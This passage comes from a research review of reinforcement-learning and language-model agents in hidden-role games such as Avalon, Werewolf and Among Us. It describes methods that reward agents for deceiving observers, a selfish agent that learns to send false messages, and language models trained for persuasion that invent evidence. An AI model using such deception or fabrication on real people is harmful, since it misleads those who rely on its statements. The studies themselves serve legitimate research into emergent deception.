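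Serrino and colleagues also tracked the probability that DeepRole gave to the true pair of spies when it was a Resistance player among four humans. This probability rose quickly towards certainty in games where three missions succeeded, but DeepRole often failed to identify the spies in games where three missions failed. DeepRole's votes depend on its beliefs, so good inference could have helped win the games. But the probability also rose faster in successful games when DeepRole only watched humans play and its beliefs could not affect the result, which shows that correct inference can accompany a win without causing it. The researchers suggest that games with three successful missions gave everyone better evidence.

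Still, the all-human games are good evidence that DeepRole's inference works on unfamiliar players. It had not trained on human play and could not follow the conversation, yet its beliefs about roles became more accurate as the game went on. Proposals, votes and mission results evidently provide a good deal of information about roles, even without conversation.

### Finding Merlin from a few simple cues

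Two commentaries that players posted online illustrate DeepRole's style. In one game, a human Resistance member got frustrated with a teammate who kept rejecting teams that contained no spies. The teammate turned out to be Merlin, who had seemed ignorant because of those votes. In the other, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed teams without spies, and DeepRole, as the Assassin, correctly identified that player as Merlin.

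A simple classifier can identify Merlin about as often as human Assassins do. Chuchro (2022), in *Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance*, used records of nearly 6,000 five-player games from the same website to train classifiers that guess who Merlin is after three successful missions. The best was a linear classifier that used four facts about each player: how many correct votes they cast, how many correct teams they proposed, whether they were the first to propose the fully correct team, and whether their first pick was correct. It identified Merlin 45.9 per cent of the time, compared with 44.8 per cent for human Assassins and 33.3 per cent for a random guess among the three Resistance members.

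The small lead over humans may be luck, because Chuchro tried every subset of nine candidate features and kept the most accurate. But a weighted count of good votes and proposals clearly does about as well as an average human Assassin. In a sample of 455 games, the classifier and the human were both right in 96, close to the 94 expected if their successes were unrelated, so the classifier isn't imitating human Assassins. People were probably using evidence that the four features leave out, perhaps including chat, which the records did not contain.

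### Winning without a role belief

An agent can also get better at these games without evidence that it infers roles. In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) used reinforcement learning to train villagers in nine-player Werewolf against werewolves that followed fixed scripts. The villagers had no built-in beliefs about roles and no natural language, but in some versions players could send short signals whose meaning the villagers had to learn.

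Villagers playing at random would win 3.1 per cent of games against werewolves who voted at random among the villagers. Trained villagers won 4.4 per cent without signals, 19 per cent with a single yes-or-no signal, and 45 per cent with a string of nine. In a game with 21 players, the village won 42 per cent of the time without signals and 98 per cent with nine.

Brandizzi and colleagues did not measure whether the villagers knew who the werewolves were, and the higher win rates have other possible explanations. The villagers trained together and the werewolves did not learn, so the signals might have served as a shared code that distinguished trained players from scripted ones. The researchers link the improvement largely to villagers voting for themselves less often.

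### Hidden Agenda

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing a learned role belief, because both teams learn and the researchers measured how well the Crewmates' memory predicted roles. The game takes place in a two-dimensional world resembling Among Us, with four Crewmates and one Impostor. Crewmates collect fuel cells from rooms near the corners of the map, carry up to two at a time, and deposit them in the middle. The Impostor has a short-range beam that freezes a Crewmate for the rest of the game. Each player sees only a small area, mostly in front of them.

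A vote begins when a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees it fire, or after 200 time steps without a vote. It lasts 25 steps, during which players can see one another's votes and change their own. Anyone who receives at least half the final votes goes to jail. The Crewmates win by depositing enough fuel or jailing the Impostor, and the Impostor wins when only one Crewmate remains active. Each winner gets 4 points and each loser gets −4. There are also smaller rewards for collecting and depositing fuel and for freezing Crewmates.

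In each training run, the same five agents played together for a billion time steps. One was always the Impostor and the other four were always Crewmates, but their colours changed from game to game. The researchers ran ten groups with a standard learning agent and ten with a modified one.

Training pushes the modified agent to learn role probabilities but gives it no formula for updating them. A small network predicts every player's role from the agent's memory, and training corrects errors by adjusting both the network and the way the agent forms its memory. This is a belief reward because it uses the true roles to make the memory more informative. The critic, which estimates how well the agent is doing during training, also receives the true roles and the distances to other players, but the agent has neither during play.

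In three of the ten groups of modified agents, the Crewmates mostly won by voting out the Impostor; in two, they mostly won by delivering fuel; and in the other five, the Impostor mostly won by freezing them. The Impostor dominated in all ten groups of standard agents. The extra training information thus seems to have helped the Crewmates, but the researchers added the role-prediction loss and the better-informed critic together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

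#### Behaviours and role prediction

Kopparapu and colleagues describe agents camping (lying in wait in one place), chasing, pairing up and voting. Crewmates learned to keep their distance from others, and in some groups they formed pairs, while Impostors learned to freeze Crewmates who were alone. In ten games from a group that won by delivering fuel, the four Crewmates formed two pairs that stayed close, and partners tended to cast the same final vote. The researchers sorted the Crewmates by closeness before comparing them, so some pair was bound to look close. This sorting would not by itself make partners vote alike, but partners also see much the same events, which could explain their matching votes even if neither tracks what the other believes.

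The most direct measure of role inference was the error in predicting roles from the Crewmates' memory. It fell early in training in the groups where Crewmates came to win, and more slowly where the Impostor came to dominate, but by the end of training it was similar in all three patterns. So Crewmates whose memories predicted roles about equally well could be mostly winning or mostly losing. Kopparapu and colleagues presume that the Impostors had improved in the meantime. The measure shows only that the memory contained information about roles, and a separate test would be needed to tell whether the agents used it when they voted.

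#### Did the votes beat chance?

Kopparapu and colleagues report that Crewmates voted for the Impostor more often than chance in the five groups where Crewmates came to win. They base this on how the games ended and don't report the accuracy of individual votes. By chance, a Crewmate picking one of the other four players would be right a quarter of the time.

Simple cues could explain much of this success. Only the Impostor can fire the beam, and a witnessed shot starts a vote at once, so the witness only has to remember who fired. The others can follow a player who votes immediately and doesn't waver. Something like this happened in one game the researchers describe. After a failed attack, the players were unsure whether the Impostor or the victim had been the witness, and they jailed the victim. After a second failed attack, the new target voted for the Impostor at once and kept that vote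 almost throughout. Another Crewmate eventually joined, and the Crewmates won.

Crewmates may have had other clues. Only Crewmates get rewards for fuel, so an Impostor might reveal its role by ignoring fuel. The same agent also played the Impostor in every game, so Crewmates could have learned how it moves. Using these clues is still role inference, but it may not work on a different Impostor, and it doesn't require second-order belief. Votes that begin on the 200-step timer, when no one has witnessed a shot, would better test inference from ambiguous behaviour.

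*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes Hidden Agenda in a collection of tests in which agents meet players they never trained with, so Crewmates cannot rely on a familiar Impostor's quirks. However, the main score is still reward rather than accuracy about roles. The paper also describes the ready-made Crewmates that a new Impostor faces as "not particularly good at voting or detecting the impostor", so fooling them is not a hard test of concealment.

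### What followed

In 2019 Serrino told MIT News that language was "definitely the next frontier", and later researchers applied both approaches to language models. Sarkar and colleagues trained their crewmates to predict the imposter after each message, much as Kopparapu and colleagues had trained an agent's memory to predict roles. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement fine-tuning to train language models to read and influence other players.

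In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) kept a designed belief state and added a language model so that the agent could talk. They had found that two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed a basic exercise in elimination. In the exercise, two of five players are evil. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, must be good.

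GRAIL combines a language model with a probabilistic model, which does most of the inference and enforces the correct number of evil players. To judge players, GRAIL uses a network trained on the moves and results of more than 100,000 recorded games, whereas DeepRole uses its own strategy. The language model writes GRAIL's messages and reads the chat, from which it outputs only whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. GRAIL plays only on the good side, in a six-player version of Avalon without Merlin, and won 67 per cent of its games against novice human players.

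## Do agents learn to deceive when only winning is rewarded?

Researchers judged the agents described so far mostly on how well they found the other team, and paid less attention to the hidden team's play. Brandizzi and colleagues scripted their werewolves, so only the villagers could learn. Kopparapu and colleagues measured how well Crewmates predicted roles but not how well Impostors hid theirs. The main exception is a 2022 paper by Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, who measured deception directly and compared agents rewarded for it with agents that were not. When Carminati and colleagues reviewed earlier work in 2023, they cited only three deep-learning studies of hidden-role games: this paper, DeepRole and Hidden Agenda.

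### Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues built Rescue the General, a game with six players and three teams. Red tries to find and kill a general, blue tries to rescue the general, and green is neutral. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) later used a version with four blue players, one red and one green on a 32-by-32 grid. Each player sees only the area around them. Players can move, shoot in a chosen direction, or act on something nearby, such as the general.

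Players can't speak, so they have to judge one another by where they go and what they shoot at. A lone red player has no teammate to recognise or signal to, and usually has a strong incentive to hide its role from everyone.

### Bayesian belief manipulation

To encourage deception, Aitchison and colleagues gave red a bonus based on the ratio described earlier, a Bayes factor that measures how much an action changes an observer's belief in the actor's true role. If b is the old belief and b′ the new one,

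bonus = −log(Bayes factor) = log b − log b′.

The bonus is positive when the observer's belief in the true role falls and negative when it rises. Aitchison and colleagues called the method Bayesian belief manipulation.

Suppose a blue player watches a stranger who has just come upon the general. Three of the other five players are blue, one is red and one is green, so the observer starts with a probability of 1/5 that the stranger is red. The observer expects a red player to shoot 80 per cent of the time and walk past otherwise. It expects green to walk past 90 per cent of the time and blue 40 per cent, and it thinks neither would ever shoot. If the stranger walks past, the average probability of that action is

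1/5 × 0.2 + 1/5 × 0.9 + 3/5 × 0.4 = 0.46.

A red stranger would walk past with probability 0.2, so the Bayes factor is 0.2/0.46, or about 0.43. The table compares this with the factor for a shot, and with the case where the observer has learned that red always walks past.

| Red's action | What the observer expects of red | Bayes factor | Belief that the stranger is red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
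| Shoots | Shoots 80% of the time | 5.00 | 1.00 | −1.61 |
| Walks past | Shoots 80% of the time | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Walks past | Always walks past | 1.61 | 0.32 | −0.48 |

Red benefits from walking past only while the observer expects something else. Once blue knows that red never shoots in this situation, walking past becomes mildly suspicious, because a blue player would often have stopped to help the general. Red cannot earn a positive bonus on average from an observer who knows exactly how red plays. The best it can do is zero, by choosing each action as often as the other players would on average. So the bonus rewards red for blending in when observers are well informed, and red can actively mislead them only if they are wrong about how it behaves.

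### Training a second-order belief

To calculate the bonus, red needs its own view of the game, an estimate of what the observer believes about red, and an estimate of what the observer thinks red can see.

Aitchison and colleagues trained each agent's network to predict the other players' roles and what those players were predicting about the agent. During training, the program had access to every player's predictions, so it could correct an agent's guess about another player's belief.

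Unlike DeepRole, these agents learned their second-order beliefs, but they did so because the researchers set this as a prediction task. The result is not evidence that an agent playing only to win would learn to model what others believe.

### What happened with and without the bonus

The experiment compared two groups of four training runs, each run with a different random seed. Red received the deception bonus, multiplied by 0.5, on top of its ordinary game reward in one group, and only the ordinary reward in the other. Blue and green never received the bonus.

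Blue players assigned the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had trained with the bonus and 0.707 when it had not. Red's average score rose from −8.71 without the bonus to −7.21 with it. The bonus made roles harder to identify and seems to have helped red play better, but each group had four runs, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though it had the most obvious reason to hide. Neutral green did learn to deceive, although it was never rewarded for it. So reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards could produce misleading behaviour in this game.

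Aitchison and colleagues also claimed that the deceived blue players did worse than they would have done with no observations at all. They put the no-observation baseline at 0.659, which is above blue's 0.617. That baseline does not follow from the team sizes. A blue player who has seen nothing is certain of its own role, should give each of the three other blue players a 3/5 chance of being blue, and should give the red and green players a 1/5 chance each of having their true roles. The geometric average over all six players is

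(1 × 0.6³ × 0.2²)^(1/6) ≈ 0.45.

An ordinary average gives 0.53, and leaving out the player's own role lowers both figures. If 0.45 is the right comparison for the published averages, blue still learned something about roles from watching a deceptive red. We should therefore set aside the claim that observation left blue worse off than knowing nothing, though the fall from 0.707 to 0.617 does not depend on that claim.

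### Was deception unprofitable or hard to discover?

Red may have failed to learn deception because it gained little by it. A red player that finds the general can simply shoot, and one that spends time looking harmless gives blue more time for the rescue. Alternatively, deception may have been worth learning but hard to find by trial and error. Red would have to give up an immediate advantage, act harmless for some time, and then exploit the trust it had gained. The first two steps earn no reward until the agent has learned the third.

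The higher score favours the second explanation. Red scored 1.5 points more when it was pushed towards deception, so there was a better way of playing that training on the game's rewards alone had not found. However, the bonus could have raised the score without fooling anyone when it mattered. It might have taught red not to shoot when several blue players were close enough to shoot back.

To separate these explanations, researchers could take a red agent trained with the bonus and continue training it on the game's rewards alone. If red kept deceiving, deception was probably beneficial but hard to learn without the bonus. If red gradually stopped, deception probably had no net benefit, at least against opponents that were also learning.

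The result for green also needs careful interpretation. Green may have learned that it did better when others mistook its role. But a neutral player can also mislead others by accident, if pursuing its own goal looks like what another team does.

### A later test of the same bonus

In 2026, Sane and colleagues retested the bonus in Rescue the General and got a less favourable result. They compared it with training on the game's reward alone and with a new method for influencing observers' beliefs without specifying in advance how those beliefs should change.

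The method trains a network, called a belief critic, to predict how much reward tends to follow when observers hold particular beliefs about the agent. The program then calculates how a small change in the agent's behaviour would alter those beliefs over the next few actions, and adjusts the behaviour to encourage the beliefs for which the critic predicts the most reward. The agent should therefore learn to hide its role if being mistaken for an ally leads to more wins, and to reveal it if being recognised by an ally does. The only reward comes from the game, but the researchers built in the idea that other players' beliefs matter and a rule for how those beliefs change.

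They also applied the method to a wordless version of five-player Avalon. The table gives the win rates of the agent being trained, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training method | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.101 (0.042) | 0.343 (0.032) |
| Game reward plus deception bonus | 0.047 (0.011) | 0.243 (0.098) |
| Belief shaping, 1 step ahead | 0.185 (0.073) | 0.363 (0.110) |
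| Belief shaping, 3 steps ahead | 0.205 (0.138) | 0.423 (0.088) |
| Belief shaping, 5 steps ahead | 0.066 (0.016) | 0.413 (0.039) |
| Belief shaping, 1 step, separate estimate for each observer | not reported | 0.557 (0.048) |
| Belief shaping, 3 steps, separate estimate for each observer | not reported | 0.507 (0.012) |

In both games, agents trained with the deception bonus won less often than agents trained on the game's reward alone. Sane and colleagues conclude that the bonus makes agents so artificially cautious that observers can easily detect them. The last row of the worked example shows that this could happen, but win rates alone cannot confirm it. The differences in win rate are also only about as large as their standard errors. They cast doubt on the benefit that Aitchison and colleagues found, but they don't show that the bonus does harm. The two studies may not conflict, since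 Aitchison and colleagues reported red's score, while Sane and colleagues reported how often red won.

Sane and colleagues also call the bonus short-sighted because the program calculates it one action at a time, but this criticism is only partly fair. A reinforcement learner tries to increase its total reward over the game, and if each new belief becomes the starting point for the next, the bonuses add up to log(first belief/last belief). Apart from the usual discounting of later rewards, the agent is therefore rewarded according to the observer's final belief. The more serious problem is that the bonus always rewards concealment, even when an agent would do better to let an ally recognise it.

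In Avalon, belief shaping worked best when the agent estimated each observer's view separately. An agent that did this and looked one step ahead won 55.7 per cent of its games, compared with 34.3 per cent for an agent trained on the game's reward alone, a gap of nearly four standard errors. In Rescue the General, the apparent gains are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Looking five steps ahead in that game gave a lower win rate than training on reward alone, which fits the researchers' proof that errors in the estimated beliefs can accumulate with each extra step.

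The Avalon result lends some support to the idea that agents have trouble discovering useful ways to influence others' beliefs. With the same reward, agents won more often when the training method calculated how their actions would affect what others thought. This doesn't show that they deceived more, since some of the improvement could have come from agents making their roles clearer to allies. All the agents had also trained together, so the result may not hold with unfamiliar players.

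### False signals among trusting teammates

An experiment outside hidden-role games gives clearer evidence of deception that was not itself rewarded. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained six agents to explore a grid together. An agent earned a reward for entering a square that no agent had visited. The agents could send one another strings of numbers, whose meaning they learned in training.

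The researchers first trained all six agents to increase the team's total reward. They then replaced one with another agent and trained it to increase only its own reward, while the other five stayed fixed. When the new agent could send messages, it earned 103.7 on average and the others averaged 45.6 each. When it could not, it earned 45.5 and the others averaged 58.6.

Blumenkamp and Prorok interpreted the messages by training a separate network to reconstruct a sender's surroundings from them. The cooperative agents' messages matched their surroundings, but the selfish agent's messages were false. These false messages also distorted the other agents' estimates of which squares the team had already covered. The selfish agent's reward included no term for lying. In an environment where agents did not compete for squares, the selfish agent performed the same whether or not it could communicate.

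This agent had two advantages that red lacked in Rescue the General. Its training method accounted for how its messages changed the other agents' actions, which made useful lies easier to find, and the agents it deceived had trained only with honest teammates. When the researchers let the other five continue training alongside it, their average recovered to 60.8 and the selfish agent's fell to 32.9.

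The recovery suggests another reason red might not learn to deceive. When all the players learn together, blue can adapt to a trick almost as soon as red finds it, so the trick may never help red win for long enough for training to reinforce it. In that case, the final agents would not deceive, even though red could discover deception and benefit from it for a while.

### Rewarding accurate prediction

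Researchers can also reward an agent for understanding others without rewarding it for misleading them. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a game where two "good" agents and an adversary move around two landmarks, one of which is the target. The good agents do better by staying near the target while keeping the adversary away from it. The adversary has to work out which landmark is the target from how the good agents move. Everyone knows who is on which side, so this is not a hidden-role game.

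All the agents in the main comparison learned to predict facts about the game, such as which landmark was the target. Some also received a reward for predicting what the other agents believed. When the good agents had this extra reward, their average score rose from 2.21 to 2.76 and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. When only the adversary had it, its score rose to −14.01 and the good agents' fell to 1.64.

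In some games, good agents with the extra reward swapped landmarks, which could confuse an adversary watching them. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary and did not report whether the swaps changed the adversary's beliefs. Still, the experiment suggests that second-order prediction can help an agent compete even when nobody tells it to deceive.

### Concealment in Hidden Agenda

Hidden Agenda, a game by Kopparapu and colleagues, is the closest later comparison with red's failure because both sides learned and the Impostor got no reward for hiding its role. But the Impostor got a point for each Crewmate it froze, as well as the reward for winning, so it was not trained on outcomes alone.

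In groups where the Impostor came to dominate, it learned to freeze only isolated Crewmates. This conceals its role because the others don't see who fired. The tactic may be much easier to learn than the deception red needed. A shot seen by another Crewmate starts a vote at once, and the Impostor can lose the game a few moves later. Training can therefore teach the Impostor to avoid witnesses even if it never estimates what they would believe.

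Bluffs can bring similarly quick rewards in a purely competitive game. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, an agent for a two-player board game in which each side hides the ranks of its pieces. In one game, DeepNash chased an opponent's strong piece with a weak, unrevealed piece, as if the weak piece were its strongest. The opponent sent its Spy to capture the supposedly strong piece and lost the Spy.

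Avoiding witnesses keeps Crewmates from learning the truth, but deception in the stricter sense would make their beliefs less accurate. Kopparapu and colleagues did not measure whether the Impostor did this, for example by acting like a Crewmate when others were watching. One could test whether an Impostor had learned to look innocent, or only to fire when unseen, by applying the Bayes factor to its movements in front of witnesses before it fires.

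## How can a language model be trained to listen and speak in these games?

A language model can join a Werewolf discussion without training, so researchers have to decide which part of its play to improve. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained only the choice between possible moves. For their agent, first released in 2023 and designed for seven-player games, they prompted GPT-3.5 to separate likely truths from likely lies, guess everyone's role and suggest three different actions. A small network then picked one of the three. It learned mainly from wins and losses, with smaller rewards for steps such as voting for a Werewolf.

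The network was meant to correct predictable habits in language models. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 wrote every time that it should choose at random, but it chose rock too often. In Werewolf, a prompted agent playing the Doctor protected someone else on the first night 38 per cent of the time, although the best move was to protect itself. The trained agent protected itself 94 per cent of the time.

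Playing with six humans, the agent won 52 per cent of its games, the same share as a human in its place, while a purely prompted agent won 42 per cent. However, the agent inferred roles entirely through prompting, and this inference contributed to its success. After Xu and colleagues had removed the trained network and the choice of actions, also removing the role-guessing step cut the village's win rate from 22 to 16 per cent.

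In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) went on to train the speaker. They had Llama-3-8B play 1,000 games against itself and grouped its statements by meaning into a few "latent strategies" for each role, such as hiding one's role or claiming to be the Seer. This made the game small enough for CFR, the method behind DeepRole, to compute which types of statement to use and when. The researchers then fine-tuned the language model to prefer the types that CFR favoured, and repeated the whole process twice.

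In the first round, Werewolves sometimes gave away their role by accident. These slips later disappeared, and Werewolves began posing as the Seer and inventing results. The village side also got better at identifying roles. The researchers asked it to do so before each vote, and its accuracy on Werewolves rose from 59 to 72 per cent over the three rounds. Its win rate against the final agent rose from 18 to 27 per cent.

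This improvement may have come from better speaking rather than better listening. The fine-tuning examples were all discussion statements, and the village players were copies of one another. A Seer who had learned to accuse Werewolves openly would have made everyone else's guesses more accurate.

### A learned estimate of who suspects whom

Neither Werewolf agent had a trained estimate of what the other players thought. *MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) added one to an agent for One Night Ultimate Werewolf. A network with 25.4 million parameters receives a simplified record of the discussion, with entries such as "player 2 suspects player 4", and labels for each speaker's facial expression and tone of voice. For every pair of players, it estimates the probability that the first believes the second is a werewolf. These estimates are second-order beliefs, and the network is the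 only trained part of MultiMind.

MultiMind's network was first trained to predict suspicion on 5,300 games played by language models, in which every player was asked after each statement whom they suspected. It was then fine-tuned on recordings of people playing. Before MultiMind speaks, it searches combinations of up to three claims for the one that the network predicts will make the other players suspect it least. A prompted language model then turns those claims into sentences.

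In 400 games with mixed groups of agents, MultiMind won 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for the next best agent. Its estimates of suspicion seem to have helped, since its win rate against a simple prompted agent rose from 51 to 66 per cent when the search could test 500 possibilities instead of 200. But, like the agents of Aitchison and colleagues, the network learned second-order beliefs only because the researchers trained it to predict them. The search also always tries to make the agent look innocent, as Bayesian belief manipulation does, even when a villager would help its side more by exposing a werewolf.

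### Training one model to do both

Sarkar and colleagues trained a single language model to move, listen, speak and vote in their text version of Among Us. They used RWKV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of reprocessing the whole game history. This greatly reduces computation, because one player's record of a game often runs to tens of thousands of tokens (words or word fragments).

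The standard game takes place on a two-by-two grid of rooms, and each of the four crewmates has four tasks. At each step, each player sees which room they are in, who else is there and who is leaving, then chooses from a list of permitted moves. When someone reports a body, everyone speaks twice in random order, using at most 20 tokens each time, and then votes.

The vote matters a lot in a game this small. The first murder leaves three crewmates and the imposter. If the players vote out a crewmate, only two remain, and the imposter wins with the next murder unless the crew finishes its tasks first.

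#### The listening loss and the speaking reward

Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each living crewmate whom they would vote for. It doesn't use the answers in the game. It reads the probability that the model gives to voting for each player and treats this as the crewmate's role belief. If a crewmate gives the true imposter probability p, the listening loss is

−log p.

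The loss is zero when the crewmate gives the right answer a probability p of 1, and it grows quickly as p approaches zero. The program has access to the imposter's identity, so it can correct each crewmate directly.

There is no equivalent right answer for what a crewmate should say, so speaking requires reinforcement learning. The program adds up the probability each living crewmate assigns to the true imposter, before and after a message. The speaker's reward is the change in that sum.

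Suppose Green is the imposter and the surviving crewmates are Blue, Pink and Yellow. Blue saw Green near the body and tells the others. The table shows how this message might affect them, using natural logarithms.

| Crewmate | Belief in Green before | Belief in Green after | Listening loss before | Listening loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Pink | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
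| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Total | 1.35 | 1.80 | 2.81 | 1.62 |

Blue's reward for this message is 1.80 − 1.35 = 0.45, nearly half the reward of 1 for winning the game. If Green then replies by accusing Pink, and Yellow's belief in Green falls from 0.45 to 0.30 while the others' beliefs stay the same, the sum falls by 0.15. Imposters get the opposite reward, so Green earns 0.15 for misleading Yellow.

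Blue can learn to send such messages without estimating what Pink or Yellow believes, because the program measures their beliefs during training. The sum also includes the speaker's own belief, so a crewmate could earn some reward by becoming more certain after sending its own message.

#### What each part of the training added

Sarkar and colleagues first tested the listening loss alone, on games with random moves and chat from the untrained model. Accuracy at identifying the imposter rose from 20 to 62 per cent. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 65 per cent, and one with 169 million reached 60 per cent. The untrained model's chat was mostly unfocused, so much of this accuracy probably came from what the crewmates had seen, such as a murder, rather than from the discussion.

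They then compared full games, with the imposter and one crewmate both fixed as the listening-only model. Untrained models won less than 20 per cent of the time, even with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards, mainly for winning but also for completing tasks, raised the win rate considerably. But crewmates trained this way voted for every player with equal probability. When the researchers instead started this training from the listening-only model, which could already identify imposters, it soon lost that ability.

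One likely reason is that a win is weak evidence that a crewmate voted correctly. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of reinforcement fine-tuning also found that rewarding wins alone did not reliably improve play. In the Among Us experiment, the penalty for drifting from the original language model may have made the problem worse, because the original model was poor at identifying imposters.

Adding the listening loss to reinforcement learning raised the win rate sharply. With the speaking reward as well, the crewmates won twice as often as those trained on the game's rewards alone. The speaking reward accounted for only a small part of this gain. Crewmates trained without it already shared their suspicions, which gave better listeners useful information.

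Even that small gain may not be due to the speaking reward, because the two versions also differed in how heavily they weighted the listening loss. To keep training stable, the researchers set the weight to 3.0 in the full method and 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward.

*The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of speech more cleanly by training a model to rewrite another agent's statements so that the next player would be more likely to give a helpful reply and less likely to give a harmful one. A second language model estimated how likely each reply was. In Werewolf games where a whole team used the same agent, the rewritten statements raised the village's win rate from 18 to 52 per cent, over 50 games for each agent. When different agents played together, adding the rewriter to a simple prompted agent produced a smaller gain of about 5 percentage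 points overall. Training also made the statements longer, so some of their effect may have come from saying more.

#### Imposters that adapt

Crewmates might win against a fixed imposter by exploiting its habits, so Sarkar and colleagues continued with several rounds of self-play. In three separate runs, the crewmates' win rate soon settled between 0.51 and 0.56. Even the first trained crewmates did fairly well against imposters trained to beat them.

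This is good evidence that the crewmates had learned more than a trick that worked on one opponent. It doesn't show how they would do against a stronger language model, because the imposters started from the same small model and learned by the same method. The win rate also includes games won by finishing tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the crewmates identified the imposter.

### Silence as a password

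When the researchers trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent in discussions and vote for the only player who spoke, the imposter. In other runs, they stayed in the starting room and either saw the murder or voted out whoever left. With either strategy, they won nearly every game in the first round of training.

The crewmates had found their own version of the passphrase that Carminati and colleagues describe, using silence or standing still as the signal. An imposter that learned the signal could copy it, and a crewmate that didn't know it would look guilty.

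Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by freezing one crewmate as the listening-only model. This crewmate kept talking and moving around regardless of what the others learned, so voting out whoever spoke would have put an innocent player at risk as well as the imposter. The learning crewmates had to find strategies that worked with a partner who didn't share their signals. But one frozen copy of the same model is a limited test of teamwork, because human partners would differ from the model much more than the copy does.

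The usual penalty for drifting from the original model was not enough to keep the chat in English. The models began to use codes for game moves in their messages, so the researchers also trained them to predict what they would observe next, which stopped this. As a side effect, the crewmates' messages came to resemble the game's own reports, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)". Other crewmates could understand these messages more easily, but a message in this form can sound like an eyewitness report even if the speaker saw nothing.

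### Invented evidence and copied accusations

Trained crewmates often named the true imposter, but sometimes made up the evidence. In one published game, Yellow finds Purple's body in room (2,0). Green says the body is in room (1,0) and that Red killed Blue, who is alive and taking part in the discussion. Red is the imposter, and the crew votes Red out.

An accusation like this can help the crew because it reveals whom the speaker suspects. Suppose a crewmate saw nothing and gives each of the other three players a 1/3 chance of being the imposter. Suppose also that crewmates accuse the imposter 80 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the two other innocent players at random, while an imposter picks one of the three crewmates at random. If one player now accuses another, the listener should believe that the accused is the imposter with probability

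0.8 / (0.8 + 1/3 + 0.1) ≈ 0.65.

The three terms in the denominator cover the cases where the imposter is the accused, the accuser and the remaining player. The calculation doesn't use the evidence. As long as crewmates usually accuse the right player, the listening loss trains others to believe them, and the speaking reward is the same whether their stories are true or false. Sarkar and colleagues found that naming a player generally made others more likely to vote for that player.

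Imposters can take advantage of this trust. The trained imposters copied the way crewmates talked and answered accusations with accusations of their own. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to back other players' claims, which sometimes helped the imposter. In another published game, the imposter, Pink, accuses Orange, one of the two remaining crewmates. Purple, the other crewmate, calls Pink the imposter but also says that Pink killed Orange, who is still alive. Orange receives two of the three votes and the imposter wins, so either Purple abandoned its accusation or Orange voted for itself.

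Untrained imposters also copied strong crewmates to some extent, probably because language models tend to continue the patterns in a conversation. The tactic therefore did not come entirely from the reversed reward.

### Rewarding persuasion without checking the facts

It isn't clear whether the crewmates were lying. Some of their messages are so confused that the small model may have lost track of events. In one game, a crewmate accuses a player and then says that it is that player. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether larger models would make the same unsupported statements. They also don't report how often crewmates invented evidence, so we can't tell how much the speaking reward contributed to this behavior.

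In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and rated its belief that the defendant should be convicted after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the total change in that belief, plus a small reward for using the right format.

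When the juror was hard to convince, the prosecutors invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. The change in the juror's belief also grew, from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor. Nobody told the models to invent claims. The model that played the juror also identified the invented claims, so the exact counts depend on its judgement, but the increase is large.

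Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutors whether their invented claims were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that the same claims were false. They made more mistakes when asked during the trial than when shown the claim separately. So some of the inventions were probably errors that the models failed to notice, not deliberate lies. Rewarding persuasion can make a model more likely both to lie and to make false claims without noticing.

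However, false claims aren't necessarily what makes a speaker persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations designed to be as persuasive as possible contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent across all conversations in the study. Among conversations with similar numbers of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. The errors may have been a by-product of saying more. In the trials, false claims tended to accompany larger changes in belief, but so did logical argument.

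Prosecutors trained to recognise invented claims did so almost perfectly, but they used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before. Penalising each such tactic directly worked better, cutting the number by 56.7 per cent for the smaller model. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts, and the model was less persuasive than when it was trained without the penalty.

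Crewmates might lose less from such a penalty. The prosecutors had to argue for conviction whatever the evidence, but a crewmate gains by leading others to the imposter, and true evidence can help. An imposter would lose more, because it has to hide what it did. The Among Us program records every move, so researchers could check statements about rooms, bodies and murders without relying on another language model to judge them.

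## Does rewarding wins alone teach role inference?

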